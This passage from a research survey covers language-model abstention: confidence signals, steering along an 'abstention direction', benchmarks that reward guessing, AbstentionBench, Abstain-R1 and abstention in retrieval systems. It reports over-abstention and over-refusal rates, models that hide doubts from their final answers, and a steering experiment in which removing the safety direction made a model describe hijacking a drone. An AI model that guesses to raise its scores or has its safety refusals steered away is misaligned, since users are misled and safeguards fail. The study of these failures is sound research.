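| Token probability | Token probabilities | Almost none |
| P(True) | Token probabilities | One short call |
| Stated confidence | Text only | A few tokens |
| Agreement among samples | Text only | Several answers, plus comparisons between them |
| Semantic entropy | Text only, or token probabilities for the original version | Several answers, plus comparisons between them |
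| Probe | Internal activations and training examples | Almost none after training |

Wang and Zhang compared 24 methods that need only a model's text output, and none was best in every setting. Among methods that rely only on sampling, SelfCheckGPT had the highest average AUROC on open-ended questions, at 78.3, and semantic entropy scored 76.1. Asking the model once to divide probability among several candidate answers scored 77.1, so a better prompt can provide much of the benefit of sampling with a single response.

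Methods that combined signals did best overall. One of them, DiNCo, checks whether a model is also confident in answers that contradict its own. If the model gives 90% to both "two years" and "one year" when asked about each, DiNCo divides 90% by the total of 180% and gets 50%. It then averages this with the agreement among samples. If 60% of the samples agree, the final score is 55%, compared with the model's stated confidence of 90%.

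Ou and colleagues tested 21 methods, 16 of them on models that answered without first writing out their reasoning. Among those 16, two measures of agreement ranked highest overall, followed by the plain probability of the answer. One of the two agreement measures, Deg, averages the agreement over all pairs of answers, including each answer paired with itself. If ten answers fall into matching groups of 6, 3 and 1, Deg is (36 + 9 + 1)/100 = 46%. If agreement is graded instead of scored yes or no, two answers that partly overlap count as partly agreeing.

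The overall ranking of the signals combines seven measures of ranking, calibration and selective risk, so it can differ from their order on any one measure. With Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest Qwen3 model in the study, average token probability had an AUROC of 71.0 on the general-knowledge questions of TriviaQA. Deg and semantic entropy both had 69.9, P(True) had 65.0 and stated confidence had 57.7. On GSM8K, almost every signal was close to chance or worse. The model got only about 2% of those problems right without writing out its reasoning, so there were few right answers to rank against the wrong ones.

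Stated confidence seems to become more useful as models improve. On TriviaQA, Wang and Zhang measured an AUROC of 73.7 for Qwen3-4B and 78.7 for GPT-5-mini when each model stated its confidence as a single number. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different set-ups, and neither tested the strongest models of 2026.

A developer who can see only a model's text output should therefore start by asking the model for its confidence across several candidate answers, and add sampling where errors are serious enough to justify it. But sampling can make calibration worse. On CoQA, averaging GPT-5-mini's single-number confidence over five responses raised its ECE from 1.0 to 10.8, probably because a few stray responses lowered scores that were already about right.

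### The abstention direction

Researchers can also change a model's activations to test what controls abstention. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, did this for the three grounds in Wen and colleagues' framework: unanswerable questions (here, ambiguous ones), missing knowledge and conflict with human values. They built pairs of prompts that differ only in the part that should trigger abstention:

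- For ambiguity, one prompt asks when the film *Casino Royale* came out, and the other specifies the 2006 film.
- For missing knowledge, one asks who wrote the invented novel *Starlight Reverie*, and the other asks about *Pride and Prejudice*.
- For safety, one asks for a tutorial on picking a front-door lock, and the other for a tutorial on drafting a weekly meal plan.

For each ground, they took 64 pairs and averaged the activations at the last token of the prompts that call for abstention. They then subtracted the average for the answerable prompts. Scaled to length 1, the difference is the abstention direction r. When the model processed new prompts, they changed the activations x at one layer to

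x′ = x + m · r.

A positive m should make the model abstain more, and a negative m less. The main experiments used Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 128 new pairs for each ground. Another language model judged whether each response was an abstention.

Itai and colleagues measured how often the model abstained on prompts that called for abstention (the abstention rate) and on answerable prompts (the over-abstention rate). Without intervention, the model refused all the harmful requests and rarely abstained on answerable prompts. Adding the direction at some middle layers, with m = 16, raised the abstention rate for ambiguous questions and missing knowledge, but it also raised the over-abstention rate on all three grounds for abstention. Subtracting the direction lowered the abstention rate on all three. Random directions had no clear effect.

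Before one such intervention, the model confidently gave a false date for a "bill" concerning the Pledge of Allegiance. Afterwards, it asked which bill the user meant. But the model also abstained more often when it should have answered, so the direction works much like a confidence threshold. It changes how readily the model abstains, but the experiments don't show that the model became better at choosing when to abstain.

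No single direction covers all three grounds. Itai and colleagues compared the most effective direction for each ground by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The similarity was 0.190 between missing knowledge and safety, 0.163 between ambiguity and missing knowledge, and 0.092 between ambiguity and safety. These values are low but well above those for random directions, which are typically within about 0.02 of zero in a space this large.

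Even a small overlap between two directions can matter when the activations are moved far along one of them. With a similarity of 0.19, moving 16 units along the safety direction also moves the activations about 3 units along the missing-knowledge direction. The model originally replied that it was uncertain when asked who plays a made-up character in a real film. After the researchers subtracted the safety direction, it named an actress who doesn't exist. Subtracting the ambiguity direction lowered abstention for missing knowledge but hardly affected safety refusals.

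Other studies from 2026 found more overlap. According to Itai and colleagues, Son and colleagues found that refusals for safety and for missing knowledge share a dominant component. Joad and colleagues found distinct directions for different kinds of refusal, but steering along any of them had similar effects. The overlap may depend on the model and on how researchers choose the prompts. In Itai and colleagues' experiments, directions from unmatched sets of prompts had weaker effects than those from matched pairs.

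The activations also separated some grounds for abstaining more clearly than others. Harmful and harmless requests were far apart in the middle layers, invented and real names were less far apart, and ambiguous and clear questions showed no comparable separation. An earlier study by Zhang and colleagues (2025), however, found a signal of ambiguity concentrated in very few neurons, so a comparison across a whole layer could easily miss it.

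These results come from two small models, English prompts, and test pairs built the same way as those that produced the directions. The pairs for missing knowledge also use invented names, which may be easier to recognise than real but obscure facts. Itai and colleagues warn that an intervention meant to reduce over-abstention could weaken safety refusals. When they subtracted the safety direction, the model described how to take control of a drone in flight, which it had previously refused to do.

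## Why do language models answer when they should abstain, and does training fix it?

Researchers can change a trained model's activations to make it abstain more or less often, but training determines how often it abstains without that change. Developers first pretrain a model to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, then adjust it in post-training to follow instructions, answer correctly and avoid harm. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that pretraining produces plausible false answers, and that the usual way of grading models keeps post-training from removing them. Three of the four worked at OpenAI.

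### Facts with no pattern

Pretraining leads to errors even if every sentence in the training text is true. Kalai and colleagues prove this by comparing the generation of text with a simpler task, deciding whether a given text is valid. A language model can do the simpler task too, by calling a text valid if it assigns the text a probability above a threshold. The two error rates are related by

err ≥ 2 · err_valid − |V|/|E| − δ.

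Here err is the share of generated texts that contain an error, and err_valid is the error rate on the simpler task, where half the test items are valid and half are false. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and false texts. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to texts above the threshold and the share of such texts in the training distribution.

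If the training text never mentions a person, a model has no pattern from which to learn their birthday. It can only guess whether a given date is correct, so err_valid is 50%. Each true date has 364 false ones, so |V|/|E| is 0.3%. If all facts were like this, the model's error rate would be at least 99.7% minus δ. Pretraining tends to make δ small. A model that always generates "I don't know" makes no errors, but its δ is large because its output doesn't resemble the training text.

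The paper also estimates how common such facts are. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The estimate builds on Alan Turing's method for calculating the probability of things a sample has missed. When many facts appear only once in the training data, many others probably don't appear at all, so many questions will probably have no precedent there.

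### How grading rewards guessing

Post-training can teach a model to abstain, but most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else, including "I don't know". If an answer has probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average and abstaining earns none, so guessing scores better even when p is very small.

Suppose a model takes a test of 100 questions. It is sure to get 60 right and has a 25% chance on each of the other 40. If it guesses on those 40, it should get about 70 right and 30 wrong in total. If it abstains on them, it gets 60 right and none wrong. A leaderboard based on accuracy therefore ranks the model higher if it guesses.

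Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks, including GPQA (hard science questions) and SWE-bench (software repairs). Nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but under its grading scale "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer containing a falsehood.

They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and an error costs t/(1 − t). The average score for answering is

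p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when p > t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. An answer that is 80% likely to be right then earns 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points on average, while one that is 60% likely to be right earns 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6. In the test of 100 questions, the guesser now scores 70 − 90 = −20 and the abstainer scores 60. (The 2025 paper gives the penalty for this threshold as 2, which appears to be a slip.)

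This is Chow's rule expressed as exam marks, and some school exams have long used such penalties. Kalai and colleagues add that the question should state the penalty and that existing mainstream benchmarks should adopt this scoring. An auditor could then ask the same questions at several thresholds and check whether the model abstains more as the penalty for errors rises.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) develop the proposal in a peer-reviewed *Nature* paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They tested a simple remedy on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using the 4,326 factual questions in the SimpleQA benchmark. Each model answered each question twice and then judged whether its two answers were consistent. If they were, the system released the first answer, and otherwise it abstained.

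All four models made fewer errors but also gave fewer correct answers. This was almost bound to happen, because the method can withhold an answer but never correct one. A developer who is judged on accuracy has no reason to adopt it, however many errors it prevents, unless there is also a stated reward for abstaining.

### Objections to the argument

Hallucination is not strictly inevitable, though some researchers believe it is. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program could avoid it by answering a fixed list of questions, doing sums with a calculator and replying "I don't know" to everything else. Such a program would answer very few questions, and the example doesn't show how many useful answers a system must give up to avoid errors.

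Web search and larger models can improve accuracy, but they can't bring it to 100% because some questions have no answer that anyone can find, such as the birthday of a private person who never published it. Right-or-wrong grading still rewards guessing when a search fails.

Kalai and colleagues argue that a few added benchmarks that penalise hallucination can't outweigh the many that reward guessing. Their argument depends on how much weight developers give each benchmark, since a developer who cares about reliability can ignore the accuracy rankings.

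The proof shows that guessing raises scores, but it is harder to establish how much the pursuit of higher scores has caused any particular model to guess. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, states that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations, but most encourage guessing. Experiments that change a model's training provide better evidence of what makes it guess.

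Like Chow's rule, the scoring rule needs a usable estimate of p, so it won't stop a model from answering when the model is confident in a common misconception.

Ordinary users don't state a penalty for wrong answers, so a model that adjusts well to a stated penalty may still choose badly between answering and abstaining when a parent asks about a child's medicine. Kalai and colleagues accept that the penalty should ideally reflect the harm an error could do, but they consider this impractical because the harm varies with the question and the user. A stated penalty, even an arbitrary one, at least gives developers something objective to agree on. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that sorting responses into right, wrong and "I don't know" ignores hedges and treats trivial and serious errors alike.

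### AbstentionBench

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets to find out how often they abstain when they should. It sorted the questions that call for abstention into six types. The examples here are illustrations, and only the one about leopards comes from the paper.

| Type | Why there is no definite answer | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer unknown | Nobody has established the answer | How many planets have life? |
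| False premise | The question assumes something false | Do leopards with wings fly faster than birds? |
| Stale | The answer may have changed since training | Who is top of the league this week? |
| Subjective | The answer depends on the person | Is city life better than country life? |
| Underspecified context | The material lacks a necessary fact | How much change does Ann get? (with the prices removed) |
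| Underspecified intent | The user's meaning is unclear | When did *Casino Royale* come out? |

Missing precedent is thus only one reason to abstain. No number of past cases would reveal the prices in Ann's problem.

In the study, caveats, partial answers and requests for clarification can all count as abstention. A small language model classified each response as an abstention or not, and its classifications matched human labels for 88% of a sample.

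The main measure is recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstains. The two best models, Qwen2.5 32B and GPT-4o, averaged 71% and 69% over all datasets. Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of unknowable questions to almost zero on medical questions with missing details. Model size made little difference. Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters had recalls of 66%, 64% and 68%. On most datasets, the models rarely abstained when they should have answered.

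Kirichenko and colleagues also compared two reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before answering, with the ordinary models they were built from.

| Model | Accuracy | Abstention recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill, its reasoning version | 81% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 75% | 71% |
| s1.1, its reasoning version | 80% | 43% |

Abstention recall fell by 20 and 28 percentage points, an average of 24, which is the "24%" in the paper's abstract. The models lost about a third of their original recall, while their accuracy rose by three to five points. Recall also fell in mathematics and science, the subjects on which such models receive most of their reasoning training.

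Two pairs of models are too few to establish that reasoning always has this effect. OpenAI's o1, also a reasoning model, had a recall of 66%, close to GPT-4o's. Kirichenko and colleagues also tested Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers released a version after each stage of post-training. The last stage, reinforcement learning with rewards for verifiably correct answers, lowered average recall from 53% to 51% in the smaller model and from 67% to 66% in the larger one. These drops fit Kalai and colleagues' argument, but they are far smaller than those in the reasoning models in those two pairs.

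Allowing s1.1 to reason for longer made it more accurate, but its abstention did not improve on one set of unanswerable mathematics problems and got worse on another. The written reasoning often contained doubts that were missing from the final answer. A system prompt (standing instructions from the developer) that described when to abstain raised abstention recall in both ordinary and reasoning models, without much over-abstention.

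### Doubts that do not reach the answer

In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied this gap in five open reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They used mathematics problems that other researchers had made unsolvable, for example by deleting a necessary condition. The prompt told the models not to add assumptions and to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information. The models still abstained on only 17% to 54% of the unsolvable problems.

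Models failed in two ways. Sometimes a model invented the missing information, such as a $9.99 handling charge, and gave a definite answer. At other times it repeated the same reasoning until it reached the 10,000-token limit. On one problem with an undefined operation ⊗, the model repeatedly noted that the definition might be missing but kept trying to solve the problem. A benchmark that records only wrong answers would miss the cases where the model never finished.

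To look for signs that the models had detected the flaw, Liu and colleagues interrupted their reasoning at various points and asked for an immediate answer. This could produce a correct abstention in more than half of the cases where a model had kept repeating itself. When asked why the problem was unanswerable, the models often explained it correctly.

Asking for an explanation reveals that the problem has a flaw. A model that finds the flaw after this hint might not have found it otherwise, so the result is weaker evidence than it seems.

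Their other test avoids this. They trained probes to tell solvable from unsolvable problems using the model's activations during normal reasoning. The probes became more accurate as the reasoning went on, and by the end most were right over 80% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. The activations therefore contain information about whether a problem is solvable, but the probes' accuracy doesn't show how much the model uses that information.

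Liu and colleagues still put this information to use by building a system that monitors the activations and steers the model towards abstaining when the activations indicate an unsolvable problem.

| Model | Abstains on unsolvable problems, before and after | Solves solvable problems, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 17% → 61% | 62% → 61% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21% → 74% | 70% → 67% |
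| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37% → 74% | 70% → 68% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47% → 75% | 61% → 62% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54% → 78% | 67% → 65% |

An existing method that ends the reasoning early also raised abstention in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, from 21% to 56%, but accuracy on solvable problems fell from 70% to 63%. Some of these models' failures to abstain therefore seem to come from reasoning for too long, which fits the AbstentionBench results for s1.1.

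### Training a model to abstain

In refusal-aware fine-tuning, developers find questions that the model can't answer correctly, replace the target answers with abstentions and train the model on the result. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) write in *Abstain-R1* that studies of this approach report better calibration and higher accuracy on the questions the model still answers, but fewer correct answers overall. They add that the refusals often follow a template and that rewording a question can change whether the model abstains.

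The examples also have to suit the model. A question that a small model gets wrong may be easy for a larger one, so training the larger model to abstain on that question would teach it to abstain too often.

Reinforcement learning instead lets the model generate its own responses and rewards the better ones. To reward calibrated confidence, a developer can ask for a confidence c with every answer and use the reward

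y − (c − y)²,

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose an answer is 60% likely to be right. Stating 60% confidence costs an average of 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24, while stating 90% costs 0.33. Honest confidence is therefore the best choice. The separate y is necessary because, without it, the model could avoid any penalty by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence.

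This reward produces a confidence score but no abstentions, so the system still needs a threshold.

### Abstain-R1

Liang and colleagues trained Abstain-R1, a model with 3 billion parameters, to abstain and to explain what is missing. One of their examples defines x by an equation and then asks for x² + y without defining y. A good response abstains and points out that y is undefined. The reward depends on whether the question has an answer.

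| Question | Response | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answerable | Correct answer | 1 |
| Answerable | Wrong answer | 0 |
| Answerable | "I don't know" | −1 |
| Unanswerable | "I don't know", with the right explanation | 1 |
| Unanswerable | "I don't know", without the right explanation | 0.3 |
| Unanswerable | Any answer | 0 |

Responses in the required format earn one more point. During training, a small language model checks the explanations against a reference.

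The reward scores missing knowledge very differently from Kalai and colleagues' rule. If a question is answerable but too hard for the model, a wrong guess earns 0 and "I don't know" loses a point, so guessing is always better. The model learns to abstain on faulty questions and to guess on answerable ones it can't solve.

In practice, the model can't be sure which kind of question it has. Let u be the probability that the question is unanswerable, q the chance of a right answer if it is answerable, and r the reward for abstaining correctly. Abstaining pays when

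u · r > (1 − u)(1 + q).

With q = 50% and a good explanation (r = 1), the model should abstain only if u is above 60%. If it can't explain the problem (r = 0.3), it should abstain only if u is above 83%.

Liang and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on about 4,600 examples from AbstentionBench datasets, with reasoning and responses written by the larger model DeepSeek-V3. They then used reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, about 30% of them unanswerable. For each problem, the model generated a group of responses, and training favoured those that scored above the group's average. If four responses to an unanswerable problem scored 1, 0.3, 0 and 0, the average would be 0.325, so training would favour only the first, which gave the right explanation.

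Without fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, the final model still abstained on 65% of unanswerable questions but gave the right explanation on only 8.5%. Reinforcement learning can favour good explanations only if at least one response in a group contains one.

The table shows results on Liang and colleagues' own test of about 2,900 questions.

| Model | Answerable: correct | Answerable: "I don't know" | Unanswerable: abstains | Unanswerable: abstains and explains correctly |
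| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 3B, the starting model | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| The same, with five examples in the prompt | 50.4% | 23.2% | 59.2% | 44.4% |
| Abstain-R1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |
| Abstain-R1, trained without unanswerable questions | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% | 3.1% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, with five examples in the prompt | 70.8% | 15.0% | 66.2% | 60.1% |

Abstain-R1 improved greatly on its starting model. But putting five examples in the prompt, only one of them unanswerable, also produced most of the rise in abstention. With such a prompt, the larger Qwen model abstained almost as often as Abstain-R1, gave better explanations and answered more questions correctly. A developer who can afford to run the larger model may not need the special training.

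Some of the clearest evidence that training can remove abstention comes from the version trained without unanswerable questions. It replied "I don't know" to 0.5% of answerable questions, compared with 18.8% for the starting model, and abstained on only 4.4% of unanswerable ones. However, its reward penalised "I don't know" more than an error, so this result comes from a rule that is harsher on abstention than ordinary right-or-wrong grading.

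Liang and colleagues describe Abstain-R1's false refusals as a modest increase over the starting model, from 18.8% to 20.4%. The difference is much larger when Abstain-R1 is compared with the version trained without unanswerable questions, which got 10.3 percentage points more of the answerable questions right. If Abstain-R1 could have matched that accuracy by answering every answerable question, about half of its false refusals were on questions it would have got right. If errors on both kinds of question count equally, Abstain-R1 responds appropriately more often than that version only when more than about 14% of users' questions are unanswerable.

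Penalising false refusals also affects how often the model abstains. With no penalty, it abstained on 82.4% of unanswerable questions but also on 36.2% of answerable ones. A penalty of 0.5 lowered these figures to 63.9% and 22.8%. A penalty of 1 gave 68.1% and 20.4%, both better than at 0.5. The formula above wouldn't predict this improvement, which may partly be chance variation between training runs.

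The gains were much smaller on questions from other sources. Abstention on unanswerable questions rose by 58.7 points on the main test, but only from 30.0% to 40.1% on one outside benchmark and from 82.3% to 91.4% on another. The main test drew on the same datasets as the training examples, so it has the weakness that Lee and Kang found in tests of novelty detectors.

### Tracing abstention to training examples

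Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, asked which individual fine-tuning examples affect abstention. They used influence functions, which estimate how a model would change if one training example counted slightly more. The influence of example z is

I(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ),

where θ stands for the model's parameters and L(z, θ) is the training loss on z. H describes the curvature of the total loss, and f measures how probable the model finds the desired abstentions on 300 separate questions. A positive score predicts that giving z more weight will make abstention more likely.

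One high-scoring example is a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, answered with an explanation that the model can't give one for a fictional character. A low-scoring example is a question about whether two pieces of music are similar "or not something you know", answered with a confident comparison.

Luo and colleagues then retrained four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, changing 2.5% of the fine-tuning examples each time. Deleting the selected examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting the responses worked much better. Replacing them with abstentions made the models abstain more often on unanswerable questions, and replacing them with definite answers made the models abstain less often. Rewriting randomly chosen examples had smaller effects.

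The influence scores therefore help in choosing which examples to rewrite, but they don't identify the source of a model's abstention. If the selected examples had been the main source, deleting them should have reliably changed the model's abstention. Many of these examples concern unanswerable questions, so rewriting their responses teaches the model something directly relevant to abstention.

The gains were largest for unknown answers and false premises, the two types that made up most of Luo and colleagues' 300 questions. They were much smaller for subjective questions and missing context. The researchers found no substantial evidence of harm to precision or general ability.

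The results were different for safety refusals. When Luo and colleagues applied the method to them, the model refused more harmful requests, but its score on a test of over-refusal fell from 0.52 to 0.25 in one version. A developer who increases one kind of refusal should therefore check how the model handles harmless requests.

### Accuracy, errors and abstentions together

Published results often give only accuracy or only the error rate, and that choice can change which model looks better. The *Nature* paper by Kalai and colleagues compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA. The older o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors, but its accuracy was slightly lower. GPT-5-mini did better once the questions stated how abstentions would count.

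The table gives a fuller comparison, using Liang and colleagues' results for answerable questions only. The scores apply Kalai and colleagues' rule to the published rates. The models were not told about any penalty before they answered.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score, errors cost 1 (t = 0.5) | Score, errors cost 3 (t = 0.75) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.6% | 12.9% | 8.5% | 65.7 | 39.9 |
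| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 11.3% | 10.9% | 66.5 | 43.9 |
| Abstain-R1, trained without unanswerable questions | 67.5% | 32.0% | 0.5% | 35.5 | −28.5 |
| Abstain-R1 | 57.2% | 22.4% | 20.4% | 34.8 | −10.0 |

DeepSeek-R1 is the most accurate, but DeepSeek-V3 makes fewer errors, so it scores higher whether each error deducts 1 point or 3. Abstain-R1 scores slightly lower than the version trained without unanswerable questions under the 1-point penalty, but much higher under the 3-point penalty. With the 3-point penalty, though, both versions score below the zero they would get by abstaining on every question.

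The newest leading models in these comparisons date from late 2025, and most of those in AbstentionBench are older, so these figures don't describe the strongest models of late 2026. Newer models may well abstain better, but a higher accuracy score would not show that they do. A buyer should ask for the rates of correct answers, errors and abstentions on the same set of questions, along with the instructions the model received.

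Developers also publish guidance for their models, but it can leave open how confident a model must be before it answers. As Kalai and colleagues note, OpenAI ranks a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, a wrong answer is worth 0, and abstaining is worth a. Any a between 0 and 1 fits this ranking, and the model should answer when its confidence is above a. A model that answers at 2% confidence and one that abstains at 98% could therefore both comply with the guidance.

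## What should a system say when its sources do not support an answer?

When a language model answers from memory, a system can only use signs of the model's confidence to decide whether to abstain. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program first searches a collection of documents and gives the model the best-matching passages along with the question. The system can then abstain because the passages don't support an answer, even if the model is confident. A lawyer or tax official can check this by reading the passages.

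### One legal question, step by step

Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, use 100 expert-written questions about criminal trials in the Australian state of Victoria. One asks whether a judge must excuse a juror who knows the accused. The relevant passage, one of 4,876 in a legal handbook, allows the court to excuse a potential juror if it is satisfied that the person cannot consider the case impartially. A RAG system handles such a question in four steps, and a speculative justification can enter at any of them.

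The system first searches for relevant passages. A word search ranks them by the words they share with the question, while a semantic search compares numerical representations of meaning. The experts deliberately worded their questions differently from the passages, so a word search could easily miss the right one. The model may then answer from memory and cite whatever passages it received. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) cites earlier work in which models were often right without sufficient passages because they remembered the answer. Readers still can't verify such an answer from the passages.

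Next, the system has to judge whether the passages suffice. The mistake here is to accept passages that are merely on topic.

The third step is to answer with citations or abstain. One model answered "No", explaining that the passage allows the court to excuse such a juror but doesn't require it to. Another response declined to answer because the context was insufficient. Under Franzone and colleagues' rules, the first response is better. That seems right, although "No" goes slightly beyond the passage, since a rule elsewhere could still require the court to excuse some jurors. A worse answer might add that the law presumes such jurors to be biased and cite the same passage, which is real and on topic but contains no such presumption.

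The last step is to check the citations. *Citation-Enforced RAG for Fiscal Document Intelligence* (Shanivendra, 2026) describes a system that answers questions about US federal and state tax documents. Every paragraph must cite a document, a page range and a passage. If a citation is missing or malformed, the model must try again, and after repeated failures the system abstains. All accepted answers met the format requirement, but human reviewers found that the cited text fully supported the claim in only 94.5% of cases. The invented presumption about jurors would also pass the format check. Retrying could even produce more citations that don't support the claim, because a model can pass the check by attaching any passage to it.

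The 94.5% is a rough figure. The test used 55 questions, and Shanivendra compared the system with ordinary RAG only in qualitative terms.

### Similar passages and sufficient passages

Shanivendra's system decides whether to abstain before the model writes anything. It represents the question and each passage as vectors, q and p, and computes their cosine similarity:

cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (|q| |p|).

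The system abstains if the highest passage score is below a preset threshold. For most answerable questions, the highest score was above 0.55. When the documents held no answer, the system abstained 88% of the time. This check adds almost no computation, because the search has already produced the scores, and it is easy to audit.

However, a passage can closely resemble a question without answering it, as with the leaflet on adult doses and the nurse's question. Suppose the search for the juror question returns a rule that judges must warn jurors not to speak to anyone who knows the accused. The rule shares most of the question's important words and would probably score well, but it doesn't cover excusing a juror. The right passage might score lower because the experts worded the question so differently from the passage. Raising the threshold would then exclude the right passage before the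 wrong one.

The passage that best matches a question may also contain only part of the evidence the system needs. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) uses the invented claim that the founder of Acme was born in France. Supporting it takes three passages, which say that Mira founded Acme, that Mira was born in Alder, and that Alder is a city in France. The first passage alone could clear a similarity threshold, and the model would then have to guess where Mira was born.

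The alternative is to judge whether the passages together contain enough to answer the question. Joren and colleagues used this test to sort retrieved passages into sufficient and insufficient context. According to Pavlíček and colleagues' summary of that study, large models tended to answer when the context was insufficient, while small models abstained or made errors even when it was sufficient. Developers therefore can't assume that a model will make this judgement well without help.

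Two experiments suggest that models recognise irrelevant passages much more easily than insufficient ones. Franzone and colleagues gave four models ten passages per question. One version included the passage that supports the answer, while the other excluded it and every other passage from the same part of the handbook. The researchers chose the remaining passages either at random or with one of four search methods.

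| How the other passages were chosen | Supporting passage included: fully correct, complete and supported answer | Supporting passage removed: correctly declines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At random | 64.0% | 95.0% |
| GloVe (word vectors) | 54.5% | 90.0% |
| Contriever (semantic search) | 57.5% | 76.8% |
| BM25 (word search) | 61.8% | 74.0% |
| Nomic (semantic search) | 57.5% | 73.8% |

The models wrongly answered about one in 20 unanswerable questions when given random passages, and about one in four when given passages found by a search method (BM25 or Nomic). A real system always uses a search method, so a test with random passages would make it look safer than it is.

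Pavlíček and colleagues found a similar pattern when a small model checked claims against Wikipedia. For 65 claims, the correct verdict was "not enough information". When the system searched a small collection of passages, it got 38 of the 39 claims right when the collection had nothing on their subject. For the other 26, the collection had passages about a related claim, and the system got only 11 right. When it searched all of Wikipedia, which has pages on the subjects of these claims, it got only 14 of the 65 right. Almost all the errors were definite verdicts, though a few of these may have been justified, since the people who labelled the claims could have missed evidence.

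Asking a model whether it has enough evidence does not reliably solve this. In one of Pavlíček and colleagues' systems, the model judged whether the retrieved passages were sufficient and, if not, named the missing fact and searched again. When searching the full collections, it got three more claims right than a single search on one dataset, one fewer on another and two fewer on the third. These differences were no larger than those between repeat runs of the single search. A later run with less random variation showed gains of one to four percentage points but used more than twice as many model calls. The model had only 9 billion parameters, and a stronger one might well be better at judging whether it has enough evidence.

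Training helps more, at least on the available tests. In *From Evidence to Judgment*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) trained four models to label each passage "supports", "partially supports" or "irrelevant" before answering. The models then classified any conflict between the passages, for example as outdated information or a difference of opinion, and gave either a cited answer or a fixed refusal. The "partially supports" label matters because several passages can together support an answer that none supports alone. When sources disagree, a system can often report the disagreement instead of refusing to answer.

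The researchers measured refusals with F1, which combines the share of refusals that were correct with the share of unanswerable questions refused. Untrained models scored at most 0.429, while trained models scored at least 0.826. Refusing all 736 questions would have scored 0.30, not far below the best untrained result. Models trained on the final answers alone did worse than those that also learned to judge the passages. However, the refusal examples for training and testing came from the same published resource, so the gain may be smaller on other questions.

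### Teaching a reward model to prefer abstention

Franzone and colleagues asked whether a reward model could learn to recognise justified abstentions. A reward model learns from pairs of responses in which one is marked as better. It then scores new responses, and developers use the scores to train another model to give better ones.

To create unanswerable questions, the researchers removed the supporting passage and the rest of its "topic family", meaning all passages whose section numbers share the same first two parts, such as 5.7.3 and 5.7.11. If they had removed only the supporting passage, a neighbouring one could still have given the same rule. For these questions, abstaining is better than giving any answer.

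If the refusal were the better response in every pair, the reward model could succeed by always preferring refusals. Needless refusals are also a problem, since the models failed to attempt an answer about 19% of the time even when they received only the supporting passage. In half of the 1,220 pairs, an answer is therefore labeled better than a refusal because the supporting passage was present, and in 347 a refusal is labeled better because the passage was absent. The remaining pairs each contain two answers, ranked first by whether the passages support them, then by correctness, and then by completeness.

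A drawback of this ranking is that any attempted answer, even a wrong or unsupported one, ranks above a refusal when the supporting passage is present. A lawyer who misses a deadline because of a wrong answer would probably have preferred a refusal. The reward in Abstain-R1 similarly scored a wrong answer to an answerable question higher than "I don't know".

The first attempt at training also taught the model little, largely because it could rely on the length of a response instead of checking the passages. Refusals averaged about 11 tokens and answers about 100. The researchers then rewrote the responses to be similar in length. The table shows how often Ministral-8B, a small open model, picked the better response. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

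| Training data | Better response picked |
| --- | --- |
| None | 59.3% |
| General pairs | 67.6% |
| Original legal pairs | 61.9% |
| General pairs and original legal pairs | 66.0% |
| General pairs and length-balanced legal pairs | 84.9% |

Some of the skill carried over to American law. On yes-or-no questions about housing statutes, accuracy rose from 54.2% to 70.4% after training. The untrained model had almost always chosen "Yes". Accuracy on 117 bar exam questions rose from 56.4% to 60.7%, a gain small enough that it could be due to chance.

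These figures measure how well the model ranks finished responses. The researchers did not test whether a chatbot trained with this reward model would abstain at the right times. Language models, not lawyers, labelled the responses, although four of them largely agreed.

### When the case itself is incomplete

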